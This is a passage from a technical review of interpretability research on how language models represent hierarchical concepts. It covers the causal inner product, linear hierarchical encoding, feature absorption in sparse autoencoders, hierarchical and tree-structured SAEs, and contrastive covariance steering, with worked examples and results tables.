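The theory of the causal inner product offers a simpler explanation for the last layer. It predicts that the steering direction is Σ⁻¹γ_W, where γ_W is the word-pair direction. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the components along high-variance axes. For example, if the variances along two axes are 4 and 1 and the word-pair direction is (2, 1), the steering direction is (0.5, 1), and the first axis's share of the squared length falls from 80% to 20%. The observed contrast fits this prediction, but measuring the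 angle between the activation direction and Σ⁻¹γ_W would be a more direct test.

Σ⁻¹γ_W does not explain the scores in earlier layers, where the theory does not apply. The average score was near zero in the input embeddings, −0.17 after the first layer, −0.30 halfway through the model, and −0.28 at the last layer. Most of the change therefore happens long before the model produces its prediction.

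The choice of metric matters a great deal when comparing parent and child concepts. Suppose the vocabulary's variance is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and two concept directions are (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1). Their cosine is −0.92 under the dot product but 0.6 under uᵀΣv, because weighting by variance makes the small first coordinate contribute more than the second. In the real models, the largest eigenvalue is between 2,600 and 284,000 times the smallest, even after Acharya and colleagues added a constant to every eigenvalue to stabilise the calculation. With such a range, a small component along a high-variance axis can determine whether an innovation appears orthogonal to its parent.

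### Steering with the loud and quiet components

Acharya and colleagues suspect that high-variance axes mostly carry grammar. If so, steering along them should do more damage to a model's fluency. They first trained probes to recognise parts of speech from either the top or the bottom tenth of the axes by variance. On English text, the top tenth worked better in six of eight models, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points. The bottom tenth worked better in the other two, both Qwen 2.5 models, and in both models tested on Chinese.

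For the steering test, they split each of the 27 concept directions into its components along the top and bottom tenths of the axes. They added one component at a time at four depths between 50% and 87% of the model. Then they measured the increase in perplexity, a score of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, on ten Wikipedia passages. Of the settings that the researchers considered usable, the table shows for each model the one where the difference was largest relative to its variation across concepts. The steering strength is α:

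| Model | α | Perplexity, top tenth | Perplexity, bottom tenth | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | +4.8% | +1.8% | < 0.0001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | +383% | +223% | < 0.0001 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | +4.6% | +2.9% | 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | +2.4% | +1.5% | 0.0045 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | +5.6% | +5.1% | 0.12 |

The researchers tried 30 combinations of model and strength, and kept only the 13 in which neither component raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. Seven of these showed a significant difference, and in all seven the top tenth did more damage. The cut-off is sensible, since comparing two collapsed models is meaningless, but the researchers chose it after running the experiment. It also removes the one significant result in the opposite direction, from Qwen2.5-3B at a strength of 20.

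The p-values were not corrected for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction for 30 tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0017. At that threshold, the result for Qwen2.5-3B is no longer significant, leaving significant results for three of the five models. The tests also treat the 27 concepts as independent, although several, such as the verb endings, overlap.

The difference may have little to do with grammar. At the last layer, the variance of the logit changes that a vector v causes is vᵀΣv, so a vector along high-variance axes disturbs the output more by definition. In these models, the top tenth of the axes holds 26–40% of the vocabulary's variance and the bottom tenth holds 1.5–2.6%. If Σ also determined the effect in the middle of a model, vectors of equal length would have an effect at least ten times as large in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth, with the same ratio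 at every strength. The perplexity increases in the table differ by a factor of only 1.1 to 2.7, but in Gemma 2 2B at a strength of 50 they were 982% and 14%, a factor of 70. Unequal lengths cannot explain why the ratio changes so much with strength, so Σ is at best a rough guide to a vector's effect in the middle of a model. Splitting random vectors in the same way would show whether the difference is specific to concepts. It is also unknown whether the bottom component changes the intended concept as strongly as the top one. It may do less damage only because it has less effect overall.

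### From child to parent with a linear map

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* uses a method called Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE), which extracts a direction for each parent concept from how the model maps a child concept to its parent. LHE uses activations rather than unembedding vectors, so it works for concepts whose names span several tokens.

The researchers built hierarchies in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. The location hierarchy runs from cities through countries and regions to continents, as in Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. At the lowest level, the largest hierarchy has almost 28,000 cities and the smallest has 224 people. For each of four models, the researchers kept only the parent–child pairs that the model identified correctly in a multiple-choice question, so the results describe how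 a model represents relationships it has learned.

For each domain and each step in the hierarchy, such as from country to region, LHE works as follows:

1. Record the child's activation s at the last token of its name, at an earlier layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is layer 12 of 32.
2. Record the parent's activation o at a later layer, here layer 21, averaged over the parent's tokens.
3. Approximate the model's computation by a linear map, o ≈ Ws + b. W is the average, over eight examples, of the derivatives of o with respect to s.
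4. Run the map backwards. Calculate W†(o − b) for the parent's activation, where W† is an approximate inverse of W, and scale the average result to length 1.

The result is a direction in the space of child activations that represents, for example, "part of Japan". The inverse keeps only the directions in which W has a strong effect. Suppose W doubles the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.1, and o − b is (2, 0.1). An exact inverse gives (1, 1) but multiplies any noise in the second coordinate by ten. Dropping the weak direction gives (1, 0).

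The researchers split each domain at the top of the tree. In the location domain, they trained the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. This tested whether the maps worked for countries and regions that were not in the training data.

They scored the directions in two ways. Accuracy is the share of children whose activation has its largest dot product with the direction of the correct parent. Since all directions have length 1, no parent gains an advantage from a longer vector. Causality is the share of successful interventions. To change the parent of "Paris" from France to Germany, they replaced the activation h of its last token at every layer by

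h + β‖h‖(v_Germany − v_France),

where β sets the strength. The intervention succeeded if "Germany" became more probable than "France".

They compared LHE with the average activation of a parent's children and with a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes. The SVM received some of the test data during training, because it can't predict parents it has never seen. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy and causality were:

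| Domain | Average of children | SVM | LHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 / 0.05 | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.52 / 0.35 |
| People | 0.47 / 0.10 | 0.63 / 0.32 | 0.89 / 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.35 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 / 0.18 | 0.55 / 0.28 | 0.72 / 0.57 |

LHE was better in every domain on both measures. The success criterion is lenient, because the new parent only has to rank above the old one, not become the model's answer. But the low scores for simple averages show that pushing the activation in some plausible direction is rarely enough to meet it. An intervention to change Hank Aaron from a baseball player to a soccer player succeeded, while one to change LeBron James to a tennis player failed.

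Across the four models, on pairs that all of them knew, accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.98. Causality varied more:

| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

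Qwen3 14B is the clearest case in which a linear method can decode information but barely control it. For organisms, accuracy was 0.80 and causality was 0.12. On the full set of pairs the model knew, simple averages did slightly better than LHE at changing locations and organisms. The researchers suggest that the representations behind the model's predictions may not be linear. An unsuitable layer or steering strength could also explain the low causality.

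The prompt format also affects steering success. The main experiments used multiple-choice questions. When the examples were plain statements such as "Osaka is part of Japan", LHE's success in Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.62 to 0.83 for locations and from 0.67 to 0.82 for people. Success with simple averages rose even more, from 0.10 to 0.62 for organisations. Much of LHE's advantage in steering therefore depends on the multiple-choice format.

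### Separate subspaces with a similar shape

LHE worked best when the inverse kept between 128 and 256 directions, depending on the model, which is 4–5% of the available dimensions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* concludes that hierarchical information occupies a low-dimensional subspace. But the best number of directions is specific to the method, because keeping more adds information but also amplifies noise. It may therefore leave out weak directions that still carry information about parents. The researchers also chose the layers and the number of directions using the same two scores they report, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

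The subspaces differ between domains. When the researchers trained a map on one domain and tested it on another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but causality fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero. So a map trained on countries can help to recognise a physicist as a scientist, but the direction it produces does little to change the model's answer. The researchers also scored the overlap between the directions in the child's activation that each map uses. The score is 1 for identical subspaces and, for Llama 3.1 8B with 160 directions, averages about 0.04 for random ones. It was consistently lower between domains than within them.

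Despite this, the domains appear to have a similar internal structure. In a two-dimensional plot, the vectors for African places are close together, as are those for Asian places. Within each group, the vectors often vary mainly by depth in the hierarchy. To compare shapes across domains, the researchers grew a ball around each vector and recorded the radii at which clusters merged and loops appeared. The average distance between the resulting profiles was 1.88 for two hierarchical domains, and 4.87 for a hierarchical domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews.

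In this comparison, the hierarchical vectors are averages that have passed through the inverse map and been scaled to length 1, whereas the nouns are represented by activations taken directly from the model. The mapping and scaling both change the distances between points and could make the hierarchical domains resemble one another. A better control would apply LHE to a relation that forms no hierarchy, such as that between countries and their currencies. The distances also depend on the choice of metric, which here is Euclidean.

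### What carries over from the output layer

The best-supported claim about earlier layers is that children of the same parent share a direction. LHE finds this shared direction in all four models, for parents not used to train the map. Adding the direction also changes which parent the model names in the Llama models and, less consistently, in the Qwen models.

LHE reads the child at layers between 38% and 63% of the way through the models, within the range where Haim and McNamee found input-centred interventions effective. Its directions therefore describe how a model represents "Osaka" as an input, and they need not resemble the unembedding directions for Japan or Asia.

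LHE does not test nesting, because each map covers a single step. Llama 3.1 8B's activations correctly placed dolphins among the Cetacea (whales and dolphins), but the next step up led to fish instead of mammals. If readouts were exact, as in the output-layer theory, every member of Cetacea would also have the full readout on "mammal". No one has tested whether the activation for "dolphin" contains a "mammal" component of constant size.

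LHE's directions also can't be used to test whether an innovation is orthogonal to its parent, because they all have length 1 and an innovation depends on the lengths of both the parent and child vectors. The only direct measurement so far is from Shang and colleagues, who found averages near zero across layers. However, they used whitened centroids, for which averaging alone could produce that result.

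Researchers could measure individual innovations at one layer, using separate examples for parent and child, under each of the four inner products. If the angle were close to 90 degrees under only one of them, they would still need a reason to prefer it. A behavioural test doesn't require choosing an inner product. Adding the vector for "Asia" to the activation of "Paris" should make Asian countries more likely as the answer. If the output-layer theory also holds at this layer, the relative odds of Japan and Turkey should stay the same.

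## Parent and child features in sparse autoencoders

Methods that use WordNet synsets, word pairs or lists of cities and countries start from concepts that a researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns recurring directions from a large collection of activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction represents. This could in principle reveal a model's own hierarchies rather than WordNet's, but ordinary SAE training distorts hierarchies, and the designs that correct this build part of the expected structure into the SAE.

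### How an SAE learns directions

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation a into a list of numbers f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(Ea + b) and â = Df + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are constant vectors. Each entry of f is a feature, and a feature fires when its entry is above zero. The matching row of E is the feature's encoder vector, which detects it. The matching column of D is its decoder vector, which the feature adds to the reconstruction.

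There are usually many more features than coordinates, but only a few dozen should fire at once. A common loss is

‖a − â‖² + s(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where s sets the penalty on active features. The decoder vectors have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every entry of f and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Neither version uses labels. Both rely on the assumption that each text involves few concepts, so that the directions that allow a sparse reconstruction are those of the concepts.

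### Why sparsity distorts a hierarchy

This assumption fails for nested concepts, because a parent is present whenever its child is. Suppose that activations are (1, 1) for dogs, (1, 0) for other animals and (0, 0) for everything else. The first coordinate then represents "animal" and the second represents what "dog" adds to it. Two SAEs with two features each can rebuild all three activations perfectly:

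| SAE | Decoder vector of "animal" | Decoder vector of "dog" | Features that fire for dogs | Sum of f for dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Both | 2 |
| Absorbing | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | "Dog" only | 1.41 |

The second SAE has the lower loss. Its "dog" feature also writes the "animal" component, and its "animal" feature has the encoder vector (1, −1), so it fires for every animal except dogs. This result doesn't depend on the feature directions being orthogonal. The penalty is proportional to the length of the dog activation if one feature reconstructs it, and to the sum of the lengths of the two contributions if two features do. By the triangle inequality, that sum can't be smaller than the length of the activation. In a TopK SAE, leaving out the parent lets another feature be active in its place.

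Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) named this failure "feature absorption" and reproduced it with four artificial features in orthogonal directions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could fire only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child but still recovered the two unrelated features.

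Feature splitting is a distortion in which a broad feature in a small SAE is replaced by several narrow ones in a larger SAE. For example, "mathematics" may become "algebra" and "geometry". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines both splitting and absorption in terms of the sets of inputs on which features fire. In splitting, the narrow features' sets barely overlap and together cover the broad feature's set. In absorption, the parent feature still exists but does not fire on some of the child concept's inputs.

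Absorption also changes the measured angle between the "dog" and "animal" decoder vectors. In the faithful SAE, the decoder vector of "dog" is the innovation, which is at 90 degrees to the decoder vector of "animal". In the absorbing SAE, it points along the whole "dog" vector, at 45 degrees to the decoder vector of "animal". The activations are identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the SAE.

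Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using spelling, where labels are easy to get. The word "short" is a child of "starts with S" because every instance of it starts with S. In one SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, a general feature fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", which had its own feature. The decoder vector of the "short" feature had a cosine of 0.12 with a linear probe for S, about a fifth of the general feature's cosine. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly as the general one, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of its decoder vector that lay along the probe.

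"A Is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. No SAE feature classified first letters as well as the probes did. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature dominates. The rates are also specific to spelling and could be different for a concept such as "animal".

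### An SAE with a small dictionary for each parent

If skipping the parent lowers the loss, one remedy is to make the child unavailable without it. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, two of whose authors helped develop the causal inner product, does this with a hierarchical SAE (H-SAE). It processes an activation as follows:

1. A TopK SAE selects 32 parent features.
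2. Each selected parent projects the activation into its own small subspace, with four or eight dimensions.
3. A small SAE in that subspace selects one of the parent's 16 or 64 child features.
4. The decoder adds up the parents' vectors and the children's refinements.

The vector for "corgi" is thus the vector for "dog" plus a refinement, as in the theory of Park and colleagues. The loss also includes the error when reconstructing from the parents alone, weighted by 0.1, so that parents represent something themselves and don't just activate their children. Absorption can still occur between two parent features, for instance if one represents "dog" and another represents "animal".

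Another term in the H-SAE's loss adapts an idea from the causal framework, where a steering vector for gender must have a dot product of zero with the word-pair direction for language. The term penalises the off-diagonal entries of ED, which are the dot products between one parent feature's encoder vector and another's decoder vector. If these were all zero, adding one parent feature's decoder vector to an activation would not change the activation's dot product with any other parent feature's encoder vector.

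This "bi-orthogonality" doesn't depend on an inner product, because a change of coordinates transforms encoder and decoder vectors in opposite ways and leaves ED unchanged. But the penalty also applies to parent features whose concepts are not causally separable, and it can't reach zero when there are more features than dimensions. The penalty was meant to make features easier to combine, but the researchers are unsure whether it does. When they removed it in a smaller experiment, they saw no loss of interpretability or hierarchy, but they kept it because it reduces the number of features that never fire.

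The H-SAE was trained on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level features, and in one comparison it matched a standard SAE that used four times as much computation. Some of this gain is expected because the H-SAE can activate 32 child features as well as 32 parents, while the standard SAE activates only 32 features in total.

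On the spelling task, the H-SAE had less absorption than the standard SAE, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got larger. Its features also depended less on the language of the text. The researchers translated English passages and compared the eight most active features at the last token. The English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE.

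It is less clear whether the learned hierarchies match those in WordNet. One parent feature covers question words and has children for "what", "where" and "who", which are members of that category. But another covers marriage and has a child for divorce, and a third covers the Bay Area and has a child for Stanford. These children are related to their parents' topics but aren't kinds of them. The architecture only requires a child to refine its parent's reconstruction, and a feature for a related topic can do that too.

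### How Tree SAE scores parent–child pairs

Researchers often identify parent and child features by activation coverage, which is how often the parent fires when the child does. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show that this measure accepts false pairs. In one of their SAEs, a feature with no recognisable meaning fired on 20% of all tokens and so completely covered many unrelated features. In another, a feature for times of day and weekdays completely covered a feature for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature also fired weakly on those words.

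They therefore add a reconstruction score,

min(d*·d_child, d*·d_parent),

where d_child and d_parent are the two decoder vectors and d* is the weight vector of a linear probe trained to detect when the child fires. The score is high only if adding either decoder vector to an activation would raise the probe's reading. The weekday feature scores well with its genuine children and badly with the political one. This is a sensible criterion, although Cao and colleagues call d* the child's "true" direction, and probe weights describe how to detect a concept rather than what the model writes.

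Their Tree SAE arranges features in two or four levels. A child can fire only if its assigned parent does, and training periodically moves children that never fire to parents with a large remaining error. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each level:

‖a − â₁‖² + ‖a − (â₁ + â₂)‖² + …,

where â₁ is the contribution of the first level, â₂ that of the second, and so on. In the dog example, the first term is 2 if the "animal" feature stays silent and 1 if it fires with strength 1. Staying silent is therefore no longer free.

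Cao and colleagues trained Tree SAEs with about 24,600 features on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. The Tree SAEs did about as well on splitting and absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, a 2025 design in which the first features in the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation on their own. Both did better than TopK SAEs.

To test for hierarchy, the researchers sampled 100 parent features per SAE and counted a parent-child pair as valid if both decoder vectors were among the five that aligned best with the child's probe. Tree SAEs contained substantially more valid pairs than the other designs. This advantage is partly built in, since the researchers chose the loss to produce a high reconstruction score. Some assigned pairs still fail the test, and Tree SAEs have more features that never fire than other SAEs do.

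### A right angle that comes from training

Cao and colleagues also derive a result that resembles hierarchical orthogonality. They show that a child's encoder vector should be nearly orthogonal to its parent's decoder vector. If k is the dot product of the two decoder vectors, which have length 1, their solution for the child's encoder vector is approximately

e_child = d_child − k·d_parent,

and its dot product with d_parent is k − k = 0. The proof considers only activations along a single concept vector, so other encoder vectors would fit equally well. A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that activations have the form p·d_parent + q·d_child, and that p and q vary independently. The child feature can equal q every time only if its encoder vector ignores p, which means that its dot product with d_parent is zero.

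This is true whatever the angle between the two decoder vectors. For example, if d_parent = (1, 0) and d_child = (0.6, 0.8), the decoder vectors are 53 degrees apart. The child's encoder vector (0, 1.25) has a dot product of 0 with the parent's decoder vector and 1 with the child's, so it recovers q exactly. Accurate reconstruction requires this right angle between the child's encoder vector and the parent's decoder vector, so the angle isn't evidence of how the model arranges "animal" and "dog". Cao and colleagues observe that the right angle can't be used to distinguish true pairs from false ones, so they train a separate probe.

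The angle between the parent and child decoder vectors relates more closely to the theory of hierarchies, because a decoder vector in a faithful SAE represents the innovation. For pairs with complete coverage, Cao and colleagues report absolute cosines of 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. Random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would average about 0.029. The reported values are therefore weak evidence that orthogonality is specific to parent and child features, particularly because pairs with complete coverage can also be unrelated. The training loss also tends to reduce overlap between the decoder vectors of features that fire together, because the overlap adds the same component to the reconstruction twice.

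### Groups of neurons and the tokens they promote

A test based on output tokens avoids these questions about angles. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for hierarchies among the neurons of a multilayer perceptron. They collect the neurons' activations for many tokens in a matrix A and factorise it:

A ≈ ZY, with no negative entries in Y.

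Each column of Z is a feature made up of a small group of neurons, and Y contains the strength of each feature at each token. Applying the same factorisation to Z merges these features into broader ones. In GPT-2 small, features for individual days merged into features for the weekend and parts of the week, and then into one for days in general.

A causal test used GPT-2 Large and the prompt "I think that". Amplifying the neurons shared by all seven day features raised the logits of all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and, with two small exceptions, lowered the logits of the other days.

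This resembles the predicted effects of a parent vector and an innovation. The match for the parent is only approximate, because a parent vector should leave the odds of "Friday" over "Sunday" unchanged. The shared neurons raised "Friday" by 1.3 more than "Sunday", which multiplies those odds by 3.7.

Shafran and colleagues then tested many hierarchies at once in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They amplified each feature separately and recorded which tokens' logits rose most. Coverage is the share of the children's top ten tokens that also appear among the parent's top 50:

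| Model | Parents tested | Coverage by the parent | Coverage with random children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

Children of the same parent shared almost no top tokens, so near-identical children don't explain the result. But the random baseline is too easy to beat. The factorisation computes each parent as a weighted combination of lower-level features, much as a class mean combines the words of its subclasses. A parent should therefore promote some of its children's tokens even if the children have no common meaning. A better control would build artificial parents from randomly chosen features.

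Most of the test sentences also relate parts to wholes, such as tires to cars. A tire is not a kind of car, so these are not parent and child concepts in the sense of set inclusion. The results are evidence that related concepts share neurons, most clearly in the weekday experiment.

### What the reconstruction error measures

Of these studies, only the H-SAE study used the causal inner product, and only in its side experiment on Gemma's unembedding vectors. The main H-SAE experiments at layer 20 measured reconstruction error with the dot product, as did Tree SAE and the neuron factorisation. The spelling and token-coverage tests measure effects on logits, which requires no inner product, but the researchers used Euclidean methods to find the features they tested.

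The choice of inner product matters more for an SAE than for a linear probe without a weight penalty, which can compensate for any change of coordinates. Squared error gives a direction with ten times the spread a hundred times the weight, so training assigns most of the SAE's limited features to high-variance directions. Replacing ‖a − â‖² with (a − â)ᵀM(a − â), where M defines another inner product, could produce a different dictionary and different parent features. As with angles, there is no established choice of M for layer 20.

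### Unsupervised features and labelled word lists

An SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to list. The marriage feature, for example, fires on the Hindi word "Shaadi" and on a Serbian television show about weddings. Because an SAE works on activations, it can also represent names that span several tokens and separate the two senses of "crane", which share one unembedding vector.

A drawback of SAEs is uncertainty about what each feature represents. With a word list, a researcher knows which words should count as animals and can test the direction on held-out ones. An SAE feature gets its label from the texts on which it fires, and a researcher who reads only the strongest examples can easily miss texts where absorption keeps the feature from firing. In *AxBench*, SAE features also detected concepts less accurately than a difference in means did. A dictionary's size and sparsity may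 affect whether it contains an "animal" feature at all.

Subtracting a parent feature's decoder vector from its child's doesn't give an innovation, because all decoder vectors have length 1. A researcher could multiply each decoder vector by its feature's average strength before subtracting, but an SAE with feature absorption would still mix parent and child.

Combining the two approaches avoids some of these problems. Researchers can apply a labelled "animal" direction to the whole reconstruction instead of a single feature. In the two-feature example, both SAEs reconstruct the dog activation as (1, 1), so the reconstruction's "animal" component is 1 whether or not the "animal" feature fires.

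## Adding a parent or child direction

If hierarchical orthogonality affects a model's behaviour, adding concept vectors to its activations should reveal the effect. Under part (c) of the theorem, the plant ⇒ animal vector is orthogonal to the mammal ⇒ reptile vector. Adding plant ⇒ animal should therefore make animal words more likely relative to plant words without changing the odds between mammals and reptiles. This prediction depends only on the unembedding vectors when the vector is added at the output layer. When it is added earlier, the result also depends on how later layers process the change, but most steering experiments at earlier layers have used topics, emotions or weekdays rather than parent and child concepts.

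### The effect of an added vector on two tokens

Adding a vector v to a context embedding ℓ changes the log-odds of token y₁ over token y₀ by the same amount after every text, because the terms with ℓ cancel:

(ℓ + v)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) − ℓ·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) = v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)),

where all vectors are in whitened coordinates. With exact readouts, all animal tokens have the same dot product with plant ⇒ animal, so adding this vector changes nothing between a mammal and a reptile.

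Adding a child contrast, however, can change the odds between parents in a particular text, even if the parent and child vectors are exactly orthogonal. Adding mammal ⇒ reptile lowers the logits of mammals, raises those of reptiles and leaves those of plants unchanged. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to mammals, 10% to reptiles and 30% to plants, and the vector shifts the mammal and reptile logits by 1 each. The odds of animals over plants then fall from 2.3 to 1.6, because mammals were more likely than reptiles to begin with and their loss outweighs the reptiles' gain.

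### Three parent contrasts in Gemma-2B

Park and colleagues added a parent contrast to the context embeddings of Gemma-2B and calculated the change in log-odds for every pair of tokens from the two parent sets and from two child sets. They did this for three parent contrasts:

| Vector added | Tokens compared | Mean change in log-odds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant ⇒ animal | plant ⇒ animal | 5.13 | 1.17 |
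| plant ⇒ animal | mammal ⇒ reptile | −0.06 | 1.22 |
| fluid ⇒ solid | fluid ⇒ solid | 9.83 | 1.11 |
| fluid ⇒ solid | crystal ⇒ food | 0.38 | 1.54 |
| scientist ⇒ contestant | scientist ⇒ contestant | 14.42 | 0.95 |
| scientist ⇒ contestant | athlete ⇒ player | −0.15 | 1.14 |

The averages match the prediction. A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170, while the average change between mammals and reptiles is close to zero.

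The odds between individual child tokens do change, however. A change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds of a reptile word over a mammal word by 3.4. The odds between mammals and reptiles as groups can therefore also change in a particular text. If the vector raises the logit of "dog" by 1 and lowers that of "whale" by 1, mammals become more likely after "She walked her" and less likely after "The harpoon struck the".

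Adding the parent vector changes the odds between a given mammal and a given reptile roughly as much as the odds between two random tokens. Park and colleagues describe the added vector as normalised, which probably means that it has length 1 in whitened coordinates. The whole vocabulary has a standard deviation of 1 along any such vector, so differences between random pairs of tokens have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The spreads for the child pairs are similar, between 1.14 and 1.54.

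The table has no control with shuffled unembedding vectors, but we can estimate what one would show. Suppose that the token vectors are random with an average squared length of 2,048, that the concept vectors are class means, and that the estimates use all the words. For parent sets with n₁ and n₀ tokens, the average parent change would be

√(2048(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)).

The average child change would be close to zero, with a typical error of at most 0.2 when each child set has at least 50 tokens. So even meaningless vectors would give a clear change between parents and almost none between children, because the words used in the test also determined the vectors and because the child sets are nested in a parent set.

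The size of the parent changes is better evidence. Every synset has at least 50 tokens, so random vectors would give an average parent change of at most about 9.1. The results for fluid ⇒ solid and scientist ⇒ contestant exceed this limit. The result for plant ⇒ animal exceeds the value for random vectors if both sets have more than about 156 tokens, which is likely for such broad categories. These results, like the held-out readouts, suggest that words in the same category have similar vectors. Measuring the changes on held-out words and for many more than three contrasts would be a stronger test.

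This test only measures the geometry of the unembedding matrix again, although Park and colleagues call it an intervention. The changes are dot products between token vectors and a vector estimated from token vectors, so anyone with the matrix could calculate them without running the model. The test can confirm that the estimated vectors have the required readouts, but it can't show that the model uses the same directions when it processes a text about animals.

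A change in log-odds may also have little effect on the generated text. *When Language Representations Interact* reports that adding language directions shifted the log-odds for many concepts in three models but gave only limited control over what the models wrote. One reason is that the log-odds of a French word over its English translation can rise by 3 while a third word remains far more likely than either.

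### Removing a topic from a steering vector

When researchers add a vector at an earlier layer, its effect depends on the text, so they have to run the model to measure it. In that setting, a vector estimated from example texts can contain more than the intended concept. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use the variation within several concepts to remove such additions. Their method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), computes a vector for a target concept t in five steps:

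1. Average each example's activations over its tokens at one layer. Then average the examples of each concept c to get its mean μ_c.
2. Average the concept means to get the grand mean μ_G, and calculate the target's displacement δ = μ_t − μ_G.
3. For each concept, calculate the scatter matrix S_c, the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over its examples h.
4. Calculate A = S_t − rS̄, where S̄ is the average scatter matrix of the other concepts and r sets its weight.
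5. Project δ onto the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues.

These eigenvectors are the directions along which the target's activations lie far from the grand mean while those of other concepts stay close to it. Consider two coordinates, where the first represents the concept and the second the topic of the text. Let δ = (2, 1), r = 1 and k = 1, with

S_t = [[5, 2], [2, 2]] and S̄ = [[1, 0], [0, 10]].

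Then A = [[4, 2], [2, −8]], and its leading eigenvector points along (1, 0.16). Projecting δ onto it gives (2.11, 0.34), so the topic component falls from half the size of the concept component to about a sixth.

To test this on real activations, Xenos and colleagues deliberately planted a topic in the data for ten concepts from *AxBench*. They sorted the instructions into five topics and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of examples from a single topic. For the skewed dataset, the results were as follows, on the benchmark's steering scale from 0 to 2:

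| Steering vector | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Displacement δ without projection | 0.306 |
| CCS | 0.543 |
| δ with the planted topic direction removed using topic labels | 0.583 |

The displacement without projection scored 0.565 on the balanced dataset, so the planted topic reduced its score by 46%. The CCS score fell by only 12%, although CCS did not use topic labels. The cosine between the steering vector and the planted topic direction was 0.849 without projection and 0.071 with CCS. The design is convincing because the researchers knew what the unwanted component was and could measure both its presence in the vector and its effect on the output.

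In the main experiments, CCS beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. For Gemma 2 9B, the scores included:

| Method | Truthful and informative answers (0–100) | *AxBench* concepts (0–2) | Personality traits (0–100) | Emotions (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Difference in means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
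| CCS | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

Xenos and colleagues tuned k and r for each concept with cross-validation, but they chose the steering strength that gave each method its highest score, so the absolute scores are somewhat optimistic. CCS with k = 32 and r = 1 throughout still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations, so tuning k and r doesn't explain its whole advantage. In a separate comparison on *AxBench* concepts, the projection alone raised the score of the ordinary difference in means by 0.28 to 0.36.

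Sadeghi and Becker support using the difference in means as a steering vector, which may seem to conflict with these results. Both findings would make sense if this method works well when the example texts differ only in the concept, and less well when they also differ in topic or style.

CCS does not test the causal inner product. It uses the scatter of activations rather than the covariance of the unembedding vectors, and both the eigenvectors and the projection depend on the dot product. Stretching one coordinate could change which directions the method keeps.

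In a hierarchy, CCS depends on the comparison texts in the same way as the difference in means does. The δ for "dog" includes the "animal" component only if most of the other concepts are not animals. Even then, a few animals among them could cause the projection to remove some of the "animal" component as if it were an unwanted topic. A researcher who wants the full "dog" vector should therefore check its effect on the odds of animals over plants.

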